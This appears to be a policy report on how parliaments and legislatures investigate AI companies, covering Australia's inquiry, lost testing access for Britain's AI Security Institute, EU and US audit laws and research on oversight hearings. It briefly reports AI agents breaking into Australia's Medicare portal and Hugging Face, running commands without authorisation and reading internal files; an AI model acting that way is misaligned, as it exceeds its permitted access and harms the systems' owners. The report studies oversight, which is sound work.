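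The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public in late September. The committee then called on OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear (AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026)). Neither planned to attend, although Anthropic asked for another date (Stan's *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (2026)). OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the hearing in Sydney on 6 October.

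Kwon opened with an apology and said OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people early, even with partial information. He took no questions from reporters, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). When the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical counterparts. He also said new real-time monitoring had let OpenAI tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

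Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. He said Anthropic would have reported one within days. The committee had no independent way to check Anthropic's search or OpenAI's account of its monitoring.

OpenAI's private email gave technical details that the apology did not need to include. It said the model had found a way to make the server run commands without a password, had read parts of the internal program files and had created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that its review had "found no evidence" of access to patient-level records. By the time of the hearing, The Straits Times was reporting a stronger claim from the company, that the agent had accessed no personal health records. A committee would want to see the logs before accepting the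 stronger claim.

The companies had reasons to attend even without a summons. They wanted Australia to relax its copyright law so they could train models on books and music, and they hoped to get public support for data centres and research labs. These aims gave the committee some influence, but attending also gave the firms a chance to promote themselves. One opposition member asked Kwon for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI. A week later, The Point published an opinion article, *AI Select Committee*, with a subtitle questioning whether the inquiry was scrutiny or a corporate sales pitch.

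The committee sent its early advice to Albanese in a letter on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies, and it wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). But an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy of the letter before the committee sent it, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Senator David Pocock, an independent on the committee, said its work was serving a political purpose. The committee's Labor chair and Liberal co-chair insisted that they were working independently.

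The government was also slow to share its own evidence. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review of the breach but withheld the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The federal police told the committee that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister gave Parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and texts. They showed that government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready.

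The committee made 46 recommendations in its final report, including evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI firms and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. For firms that train their models abroad, it suggested working through the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). This could get around the limits of a summons, but foreign institutes and the firms would have to cooperate. Public accounts up to early December mention no order from the committee for OpenAI's logs.

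### What each parliament obtained

| Parliament | Main evidence obtained | How it got the evidence | What it did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 | About 250 published pages of Facebook's internal papers | An order to a visitor who had copies | Testimony from Zuckerberg |
| European Parliament, 2021–2024 | Little from Amazon itself | Invitations, then a ban on lobbyists | A hearing with Amazon or the planned warehouse visits |
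| Australia, 2026 | OpenAI's explanation and nearly 100 pages of government correspondence | Voluntary testimony and a request to a minister | Testimony from Altman; no sign of OpenAI's logs |

Britain obtained the most revealing company documents, but its method would be hard to repeat. The committee had to know that Kramer had the papers and catch him while he was in London. Executives and litigants who have heard about Six4Three can avoid bringing their files to Britain. Australia's method is easier to copy, because a government that an AI agent has attacked will usually have its own emails and server records. It would not work for an incident confined to the company's own computers.

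The Australian documents are also useful to other legislatures. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach at least 19 days before the company replied to Greg Casar on 31 August. The activity in May and June that the reply did not describe may have included the breach, but Casar could not have learned from the reply that an agent had entered an Australian government server. He could now ask about that incident by date, and Australian members could ask OpenAI what else it left out of its reply to Congress.

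## Laws that would make access a duty

Evaluators who depend on a firm's consent can lose their access from one model to the next. This happened to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the institute test it first, although similar American organisations had received it. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In June a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

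### Why Britain lost its access

Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the original *Financial Times* report, quotes an earlier company statement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody had confirmed this. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because in June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using two of the company's models.

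Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test either company's next models. The White House had reportedly asked for American authorities to test them first. If that is right, the refusals may be weak evidence of what the firms feared AISI would find, and a British law requiring access could leave an American firm with conflicting instructions from two governments.

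Anthropic was still willing to give access to outsiders it chose. On the day the news about AISI broke, it promised "wide-ranging access" to a group that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

AISI could not insist on access because it has no statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give it any, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

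Parliament has also had trouble meeting the institute. In July 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter of 7 September that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Even when a firm gives government testers access, legislators may have to wait to hear what the testers learned.

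The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also depends on the companies' consent. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor or refused to show the auditor a model would face no penalty under the accord.

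### What European officials can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the powers that AISI lacks. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions by a deadline. Article 92 lets officials evaluate the model themselves if the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risk, the act's term for a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. They can ask for access through a software interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

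The Commission could enforce these powers from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests that month. A developer that refuses access, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have a large gap, because the act mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market. A research system that only the company's own staff use may fall outside it. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased system of this kind.

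### What American states require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not require an audit of it. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but can decide how much to show them. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal systems, normally every three months. From 2027 the office will give the legislature an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

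New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028. The state legislature passed the bill shortly before two members of Congress published a federal draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

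Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had some protection against lawsuits over injuries. Certification would have been voluntary, so a firm that feared the examination more than the lawsuits could have declined it. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help a committee judge an auditor's credentials but would not require firms to give the auditor access.

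### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed of the federal proposals. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would put a new under secretary of commerce in charge of AI security and create two separate outside checks.

One check is an annual audit of whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For the other check, a licensed "independent verification organization" would assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. This would apply to developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the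 same period, and it explicitly covers models they use only internally.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The Commission | The firm, if it wants one | The firm, but neither may have a financial interest in the other | The firm, from those the government has licensed |
| Who pays | The Commission | The firm | The firm, whatever the result | The firm |
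| What the firm must show | Documents, answers and the model, including source code on request | A published framework, reports on new models, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | All records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needs | The same, without redactions |
| Who may redact | Articles 91 to 93 give the firm no right to | The firm, in what it publishes | The firm, in the published copy | The firm, in the published copy |
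| Who gets the full report | The Commission | Nobody automatically, though the firm must keep what it redacted for five years | The firm, and perhaps the under secretary | The under secretary and the firm at the same time |
| Does the legislature get a copy? | Not automatically | Only the annual incident report | Not automatically | Not automatically |
| Maximum penalty for refusal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

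The table has "perhaps" because two of the bill's provisions conflict. The section on compliance audits gives the under secretary a redacted report, but a general rule requires the firm to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. A firm that wanted to withhold a damaging passage could rely on the audit section.

The rules for licensed verifiers are clearer and stricter. The verifier must report at least every six months and send the report to the government and the firm at the same time, so the firm cannot ask for changes after seeing a finished version. The report must also describe any important limit on the verifier's access. A firm could redact the public version to protect trade secrets, security or privacy, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood's report, but it would have to state what kind of material it had removed. The under secretary could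 review a redaction that seemed too broad, but the bill does not specify what would happen if the under secretary disagreed with the firm.

The European penalty would usually be the bigger threat. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a single refusal would have to continue for 600 days to cost as much.

### Gaps in the federal bill

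The verifiers might take a long time to start work. The largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first verifier able to take on the job. The bill sets a deadline of 180 days for the licensing rules but none for the first licence. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, and the under secretary issued the rules on the day of the deadline in late August and licensed a verifier the same day, a developer could wait until August 2028 to hire one. The verifier's first report might not arrive until February 2029. An administration that disliked the scheme could delay it indefinitely by not licensing any verifiers.

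The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with much less computing power, the law might not cover those models unless Congress amended it.

Large developers would have to register with the government but, as in New York, would not have to list the models they are running.

Developers would report incidents faster than they do now, because they would have 72 hours to tell the under secretary once they had good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" had occurred. It is uncertain whether the rule would have covered OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare portal, because the incident would probably have had to count as "loss of control" of a model, a term the bill does not define. Even if the rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to the US Commerce Department, not to Australia.

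State attorneys general could ask to receive many of the reports and could sue a firm that broke the rules, even if the federal government preferred to leave the firm alone. However, a state's lawsuit would have to stop while the US attorney general pursued a case over the same violations. A federal government that wanted to protect a firm could therefore file its own case and pursue it slowly.

Congress would get less information than the states. From 2028 the under secretary would send it an annual report on incidents, anonymised and without trade secrets. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were. Neither report would give a committee a verifier's findings at OpenAI or Anthropic.

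A committee could still ask for the verifier's report. The bill exempts these reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but that law gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. If the Commerce Department refused, the committee could subpoena the firm or the verifier, since both would have to keep an unredacted copy for at least five years. Access to these reports may be the bill's greatest benefit to investigators. Greg Casar had to ask OpenAI to count its own incidents, but under the bill a committee chair could demand a dated report that an outsider had already written.

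### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

Trahan is preparing a new version that, according to Lau and colleagues, would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so Trahan may go ahead without him. She published a summary on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

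The main dispute is over state laws. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The bill could block a state from requiring stronger audits than the federal ones even before the federal verifiers had their licences. Trahan's new version would let a state keep any law that protects people better than the federal one.

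At a conference on 1 December, a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The White House may also be an obstacle, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

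### Licensed private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, argues for them in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Her main point is that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. A market for verification would draw money and talent into that research, which a few small groups now do with whatever access they can negotiate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes that verifiers can change their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards.

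The firm picks and pays the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator at the December conference, said his colleagues were trying to work out how to prevent such a conflict if they made AI audits mandatory.

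The FRONTIER Act would take away a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned the firm and been ignored. That gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the penalty may come only after an accident. In the meantime, the bill does not stop a firm from replacing a demanding verifier with a more lenient one. Victims would also find it very hard to sue a careless verifier, because the bill allows lawsuits only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. It would be safer for the government to assign verifiers and charge firms a fee.

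Matt Schruers, the lobbyist on the panel, said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and which standards it would apply. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a model's safeguards are acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines partly as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. Two honest verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much risk a useful medical model justifies. Unless regulators narrow that disagreement with detailed rules, the bill lets a contractor hired by the firm make a judgement that should belong to elected politicians.

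### Government inspectors

Government inspectors don't depend on the firm for future work. They can also compare what they see with classified intelligence, and a law can give them a right to return when a firm has been evasive. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners already work this way, though neither group has prevented every disaster.

Inspectors would need technical expertise, and Alan Butler, the privacy advocate at the December conference, questioned whether existing federal agencies had it. The European law partly solves this by letting officials keep the legal power while outside experts carry out the evaluation. The firm then has no say over who examines it, and the government does not need to employ every specialist permanently.

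Protecting inspectors from their own government is harder. An administration that is close to a firm can tell inspectors to look elsewhere or keep their findings secret, as the White House has done with its framework for reviewing models. Congress could reduce this risk by giving its committees a right of access in the inspection law, similar to the exception that lets committees see companies' papers held by the Federal Trade Commission. A committee might still have to fight for a particular report, but it could cite the statute.

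### Leaving access voluntary

Voluntary access can be quicker and deeper than anything these laws would require in the near future. Anthropic agreed to give METR's researchers almost the same access as an employee within months of first proposing the idea, while the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might not report until 2029. Employees may also talk more freely to an invited researcher than to someone whose notes could cost the company $1 million a day. Some in the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

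A firm with something to hide is the most likely to keep evaluators out. Defenders of voluntary access can reply that a refusal is public, so customers and legislators can draw their own conclusions. In AISI's case, though, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was hiding a bad result, protecting its secrets or doing what the White House wanted.

A legal duty to provide access would make a refusal easier to interpret, because the firm would have to give a reason that a regulator or court could test. Voluntary arrangements could continue alongside it. For example, a law could require a basic examination by someone the firm has not chosen, while Anthropic could still voluntarily give METR laptops and desks.

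## What investigations change politically

Investigations can lead to new laws, change how firms behave or reduce public support for the president, but some have no effect. Political scientists have measured several of these effects, but mostly for investigations of the government. The evidence on investigations of private companies comes mainly from individual cases.

### The cost to a president

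In *Investigating the President*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) identified 3,507 congressional committee hearings into alleged executive branch misconduct between 1953 and 2006. They compared the number of hearing days each month with the president's approval rating, allowing for the economy, wars and other major events. Twenty hearing days in a month, compared with none, lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points.

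Unpopular presidents may attract more investigations, which would make hearings look more damaging to presidential approval than they are. To address this, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress was in session to predict the number of hearing days, assuming that the congressional calendar affects approval only through hearings. That could be wrong, since Congress also fights the president over budgets and bills while in session.

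The damage can build up, because in their model about 86% of any change in approval carries over to the next month. Each extra hearing day costs 0.13 points. If committees held ten more days of hearings every month for six months, approval would end up lower by

0.13 × 10 × (1 + 0.86 + 0.86² + 0.86³ + 0.86⁴ + 0.86⁵) ≈ 5.5 points.

In April 2011 Kriner and Schickler ran an online experiment to separate the effect of an investigation from that of the alleged misconduct. They showed 1,167 American adults mock newspaper stories about new rules on greenhouse gases. Among people who read only about the rules, 48% approved of President Obama. Approval was 8 points lower among those who read that a Democratic-led Senate committee was investigating whether he had abused his powers, and 5.5 points lower among those who read about a Republican-led House committee doing so. Among those who read the same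 accusation from "some political observers", approval was 47%.

People therefore seem to take an accusation more seriously when a committee investigates it, and perhaps even more so when the president's own party runs the committee. The evidence for the second effect is weaker because the difference between the two committees was only borderline significant. The participants were also unusually young, and few were Republicans.

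Hearings without allegations of misconduct had no measurable effect on presidential approval. On this evidence, a committee that only asked OpenAI for its incident logs would do little to lower a president's approval. An inquiry into whether officials improperly approved Nvidia's chip exports might lower it more, because it would involve alleged misconduct by the executive branch.

### What hearings do to agencies

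In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2025) studied improper payments, which both parties want agencies to reduce. These payments, such as unemployment benefits for fraudulent claimants, came to $247 billion in the 2022 financial year. Ban and Hill compared agencies whose officials had testified about the problem with agencies whose officials had not.

In each year after a hearing, the share of an agency's payments that were improper fell by about 0.1 percentage points. For individual programmes the fall was nearly 0.2 points. These falls are small compared with the average rate of 5.9% in 2021. One road-building programme made $697 million of improper payments that year, and a fall of 0.2 points would have saved it about $99 million. Ban and Hill found no clear effect when they used another statistical method that avoids a known bias in their main one.

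The recorded rate seemed to rise in the year of the hearing, probably because agencies started looking harder for mistakes. Similarly, if an AI firm reported more incidents after an inquiry, the reason might be better monitoring rather than worse models.

The legal scholar Brian Feinstein was more optimistic about oversight hearings. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, he used data on more than 14,000 agency "infractions" to study when committees hold hearings and what follows. He argues that hearings work because agencies fear Congress will pass a law if they don't change, so committees are more likely to hold hearings when that threat is credible.

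Congress does not set an AI firm's budget, so in that respect the firm has less to fear from Congress than an agency does. But the firm could lose investors, customers and government contracts, so it might react faster than an agency to bad publicity. Research on agencies cannot show which of these differences matters more.

### What members gain from a hearing

Members may benefit from a hearing even if it changes nothing. Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, scored more than a million statements from 12,821 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. She hired people to compare pairs of statements and pick the one that sounded more like grandstanding, for example because the member attacked a witness. She then trained a model on their choices and used it to score every statement from 0 to 100.

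When a member's average grandstanding score was one point higher than in their other terms, their vote share in the next election tended to be 0.07 percentage points higher. An unusually large rise of ten points would go with a gain of 0.7 points. Voters did not reward effective lawmaking, but political action committees, which donate to candidates, did. Grandstanding made no difference to the committees' donations. Park cautions that these are correlations, since something else may have changed both a member's speeches and their vote share.

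Members of Congress grandstand more in hearings about a problem than in hearings about a proposed solution or an existing policy, according to *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024). The differences were modest, and hearings on science and technology had the lowest grandstanding scores. But when technology executives testified to the Senate in January 2024 about children's safety online, much of the coverage focused on moments like Senator Lindsey Graham telling Mark Zuckerberg that he had blood on his hands.

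A committee that wants information from an AI firm may therefore get more from a hearing on a particular bill than from one on the dangers of AI in general. It could also start with a long closed interview, as the House chairs did with Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

### Wall Street and the technology platforms

The Senate Banking Committee began investigating Wall Street in 1932, under a Republican chair, Peter Norbeck. It made slow progress until Norbeck hired Ferdinand Pecora, a New York prosecutor, as its lawyer in January 1933. Pecora's staff read the records of National City Bank, one of the country's largest, before he questioned its chairman, Charles Mitchell, in February.

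Mitchell admitted that he had sold shares to his wife at a loss, which helped him avoid income tax for 1929. Pecora also showed that the bank's securities business had sold Peruvian bonds to the public without passing on its staff's warnings about Peru. Mitchell resigned within a week. In March, before any law required it, the bank announced it would give up its securities business.

In May 1933, Congress passed the Securities Act, which made companies disclose their finances when they sold new securities to the public. The Glass-Steagall Act followed in June and separated ordinary banking from most securities business. A third law created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, and Pecora became one of its first commissioners.

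The House antitrust subcommittee obtained nearly 1.3 million documents and questioned all four chief executives when it investigated Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google in 2019 and 2020. The documents included emails from 2012 in which Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram to neutralise a potential competitor. In October 2020 the subcommittee's Democrats published a report of about 450 pages that recommended breaking up some of the companies' businesses.

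The House Judiciary Committee approved six bills based on the inquiry in June 2021. Two minor ones became law in December 2022, raising the fees for large mergers and making it easier for states to keep antitrust cases in the courts they chose. The four main bills, which would have restricted how large platforms treat competitors and which companies they buy, never got a vote in the full House. A Senate version of one of them passed committee by 16 votes to 6 but never reached the floor.

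The most obvious difference between the two inquiries is how much the public was suffering. By March 1933, banks had closed across the country and about a quarter of workers were unemployed. In 2021, most Americans still used the platforms and many liked them. The bankers had also lost much of their political support, while the technology companies could afford a large lobbying campaign.

Democrats held the presidency and both chambers when each set of bills came up, so party control alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. But Franklin Roosevelt had large majorities in 1933, while the Senate of 2021 was split 50–50 and most bills needed 60 votes. Some Democrats from California, home to three of the four companies, also opposed the main antitrust bills.

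The two cases differ in all these ways at once, so they cannot show which difference mattered most. Roosevelt had promised during his campaign to regulate securities, and might have got the 1933 law without Pecora. The hearings may have mattered more in 1934, when Wall Street fought hard against the bill that created the Securities and Exchange Commission. A major law can also come before an investigation's findings, as when Congress passed its main response to the 2008 financial crisis six months before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported.

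New laws can follow an investigation of a technology company. Backpage closed its adult section in January 2017, within hours of the Senate subcommittee's report, although many of the advertisements moved to other parts of the site. In April 2018 President Trump signed a law, passed by large majorities of both parties, that made it easier to prosecute and sue websites over sex trafficking.

A new law doesn't prove that the investigators understood the problem. Economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan later found that securities sold by banks like National City had defaulted less often than similar ones sold by specialist investment firms. Pecora had exposed real abuses, but they were a poor guide to whether Congress should separate commercial and investment banking.

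The antitrust inquiry had effects outside Congress. Lina Khan, one of its lawyers, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2021. The Justice Department sued Google two weeks after the report came out, and the commission sued Facebook that December. Both agencies had started their own investigations in 2019, so they might have sued anyway. The commission lost its case in November 2025.

### What the AI firms changed in 2026

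The dates of the main changes at AI firms in 2026 show which of them could have been responses to Congress.

| Change | Public demands from Congress by then | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July: OpenAI admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face | None | Hugging Face had announced the break-in and contacted the FBI |
| 29 July: OpenAI agrees to admit METR and Redwood Research | None; the first committee letter came two days later | A wish for a credible outside account |
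| 30 July: Anthropic discloses three incidents | None | OpenAI's admission nine days earlier |
| 9 September: OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Several letters, two of them dated the same day | New state laws, public alarm and a researcher's resignation |
| 12 September: Anthropic and OpenAI promise to embed evaluators | Several letters and a Senate investigation | Criticism of METR's short visit, and pressure to match a competitor |
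| Early December: Nvidia announces new security measures | Interviews, a public hearing and threats of subpoenas | The Justice Department's subpoena and the company's own investigation |

OpenAI and Anthropic made their July disclosures before the letters went out, so the letters cannot have prompted them. The companies may still have expected Congress to ask and wanted to give their own account first. Congress's influence on the later changes is hard to separate from that of courts, journalists, investors and competitors.

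*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes a four-part plan set out by OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. The company would lobby Congress for mandatory safety requirements, support some state laws, develop standards with other AI firms and work towards global standards, even if these slowed the development of more capable models. OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same day, urging them to act.

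Senator Josh Hawley's letter opening his investigation had the same date as OpenAI's plan. OpenAI had probably been preparing a plan this large for more than a day, so the letter is unlikely to have caused it, but Greg Casar and his colleagues had been pressing the company for a month. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want a national law. California had just enacted two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. A single federal standard could spare the company following different rules in each state, and smaller competitors might find compliance harder to afford.

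Mother Jones argued that AI firms were embracing regulation on very different terms from those their critics wanted. Its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not neutral. Still, a firm that supports "mandatory requirements" in general may oppose a bill that lets someone else choose the firm's auditor.

Pressure from Casar may also have hastened OpenAI's warning to Australia. The company emailed the government about the Medicare breach on 10 September, a week after Casar complained about gaps in its answers on such incidents. But OpenAI's own review had already found the breach, so the company might have sent the email anyway.

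An insider may have influenced legislation more than any committee did. According to a report LaCasse cites, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September, largely because of the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December.

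The outside investigation at OpenAI gave lawmakers evidence they could use. Hawley cited it in his letter to Altman. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was also due to speak at a closed briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders was organising for his colleagues.

### What the incoming majority plans to investigate

Democrats have political reasons to investigate AI. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, cites exit polls in which 57% of voters said AI would do more harm than good and 76% opposed a data centre in their community. The firm expects scrutiny of data centres' energy costs and of chip exports, and expects state attorneys general to use committee reports to guide their own cases. Democrats won the attorney general's office from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas.

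Most statements Hendrix and Jackson collected in the last week of November were about Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into the company and into the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. Jim Himes said the House Intelligence Committee would keep pursuing the matter in 2027. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted to know who had traded Nvidia's shares before the company announced Huang's return.

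Other Democrats had different targets. Delia Ramirez and 26 colleagues wrote to 12 technology companies, including Palantir and Clearview AI, about their work for the Department of Homeland Security. Ramirez hopes to chair the House Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee. Casar and 36 others asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google. Casar's group said the company planned to cut off schools' access to its search engine if they disabled AI for their students.

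Few of these plans would reveal much about OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu are leading the campaign for a House select committee on AI, which could examine those models.

### Partisanship

Party rivalry gives members of Congress a strong motive to investigate. *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair “The Broken Branch”?* (Kriner 2009) identifies the majority party's interests as the main obstacle to sustained oversight, because the party gains little by embarrassing a president it supports. Kriner and Schickler quote Henry Waxman, a Democrat, who said that under President George W. Bush a Republican-led House committee heard five hours of testimony about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, while the House had heard 140 hours about whether Bill Clinton misused the White House Christmas card list.

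Not all research finds that party control matters. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew examined 31 investigations between 1946 and 1990 in which committees accused the executive branch of misbehaviour. Each made the front page of *The New York Times* on at least 20 days. He found no relationship between these investigations and whether the president's party controlled Congress. In a book review, Steven Smith (1992) objected that Congress may find such sensational cases irresistible whichever party is in charge, and that Mayhew needed to look at more ordinary ones.

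*Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (Parker and Dull, 2013) covers House investigations from 1947 to 2004 and reports more of them when the two parties divided control of government. But MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that committees also hold oversight hearings on agencies whose views they share, which is hard to explain as an attack on the other party. These studies concern investigations of government. Members of either party may have reasons to investigate a company, so party rivalry may matter less in those investigations.

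When rivalry drives an investigation, people can dismiss its findings as politics. In Navigator Research's *Most Americans Oppose Congressional Republicans Impeaching President Biden*, 45% of Americans called Republican investigations of Biden political stunts, and 33% called them serious efforts to uncover wrongdoing. Navigator is a progressive pollster, and its question offered only those two descriptions.

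An investigation can be useful without party rivalry. Truman, a Democrat, was investigating the Army under a Democratic administration when he exposed the faulty inspections at Lockland, though critics still accused him of political ambition. A Republican hired Pecora while Herbert Hoover, also a Republican, was still president. The Democrats who went to Krasnoyarsk, by contrast, contradicted a Republican administration, which rightly dismissed their conclusion.

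Partisanship probably did some damage to the platform inquiry. No Republican signed the final report, although one on the subcommittee, Ken Buck, agreed with much of its analysis and later sponsored some of the bills. Many of his Republican colleagues were more interested in whether the platforms censored conservatives.

Republicans chaired the Nvidia inquiry, so it was hard to dismiss as a Democratic attack. But OpenAI did not give Hawley everything he wanted, even though he belonged to the president's party. Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation, which was not backed by a subpoena.

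From January, Democrats will be asking the questions about Nvidia and the White House, which will make the inquiry easier to dismiss as partisan. They could reduce that problem by working with Republicans who have already asked similar questions. Senator John Curtis of Utah was among those who asked about the administration's contact with Nvidia's board. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said everyone with knowledge of the matter should testify.
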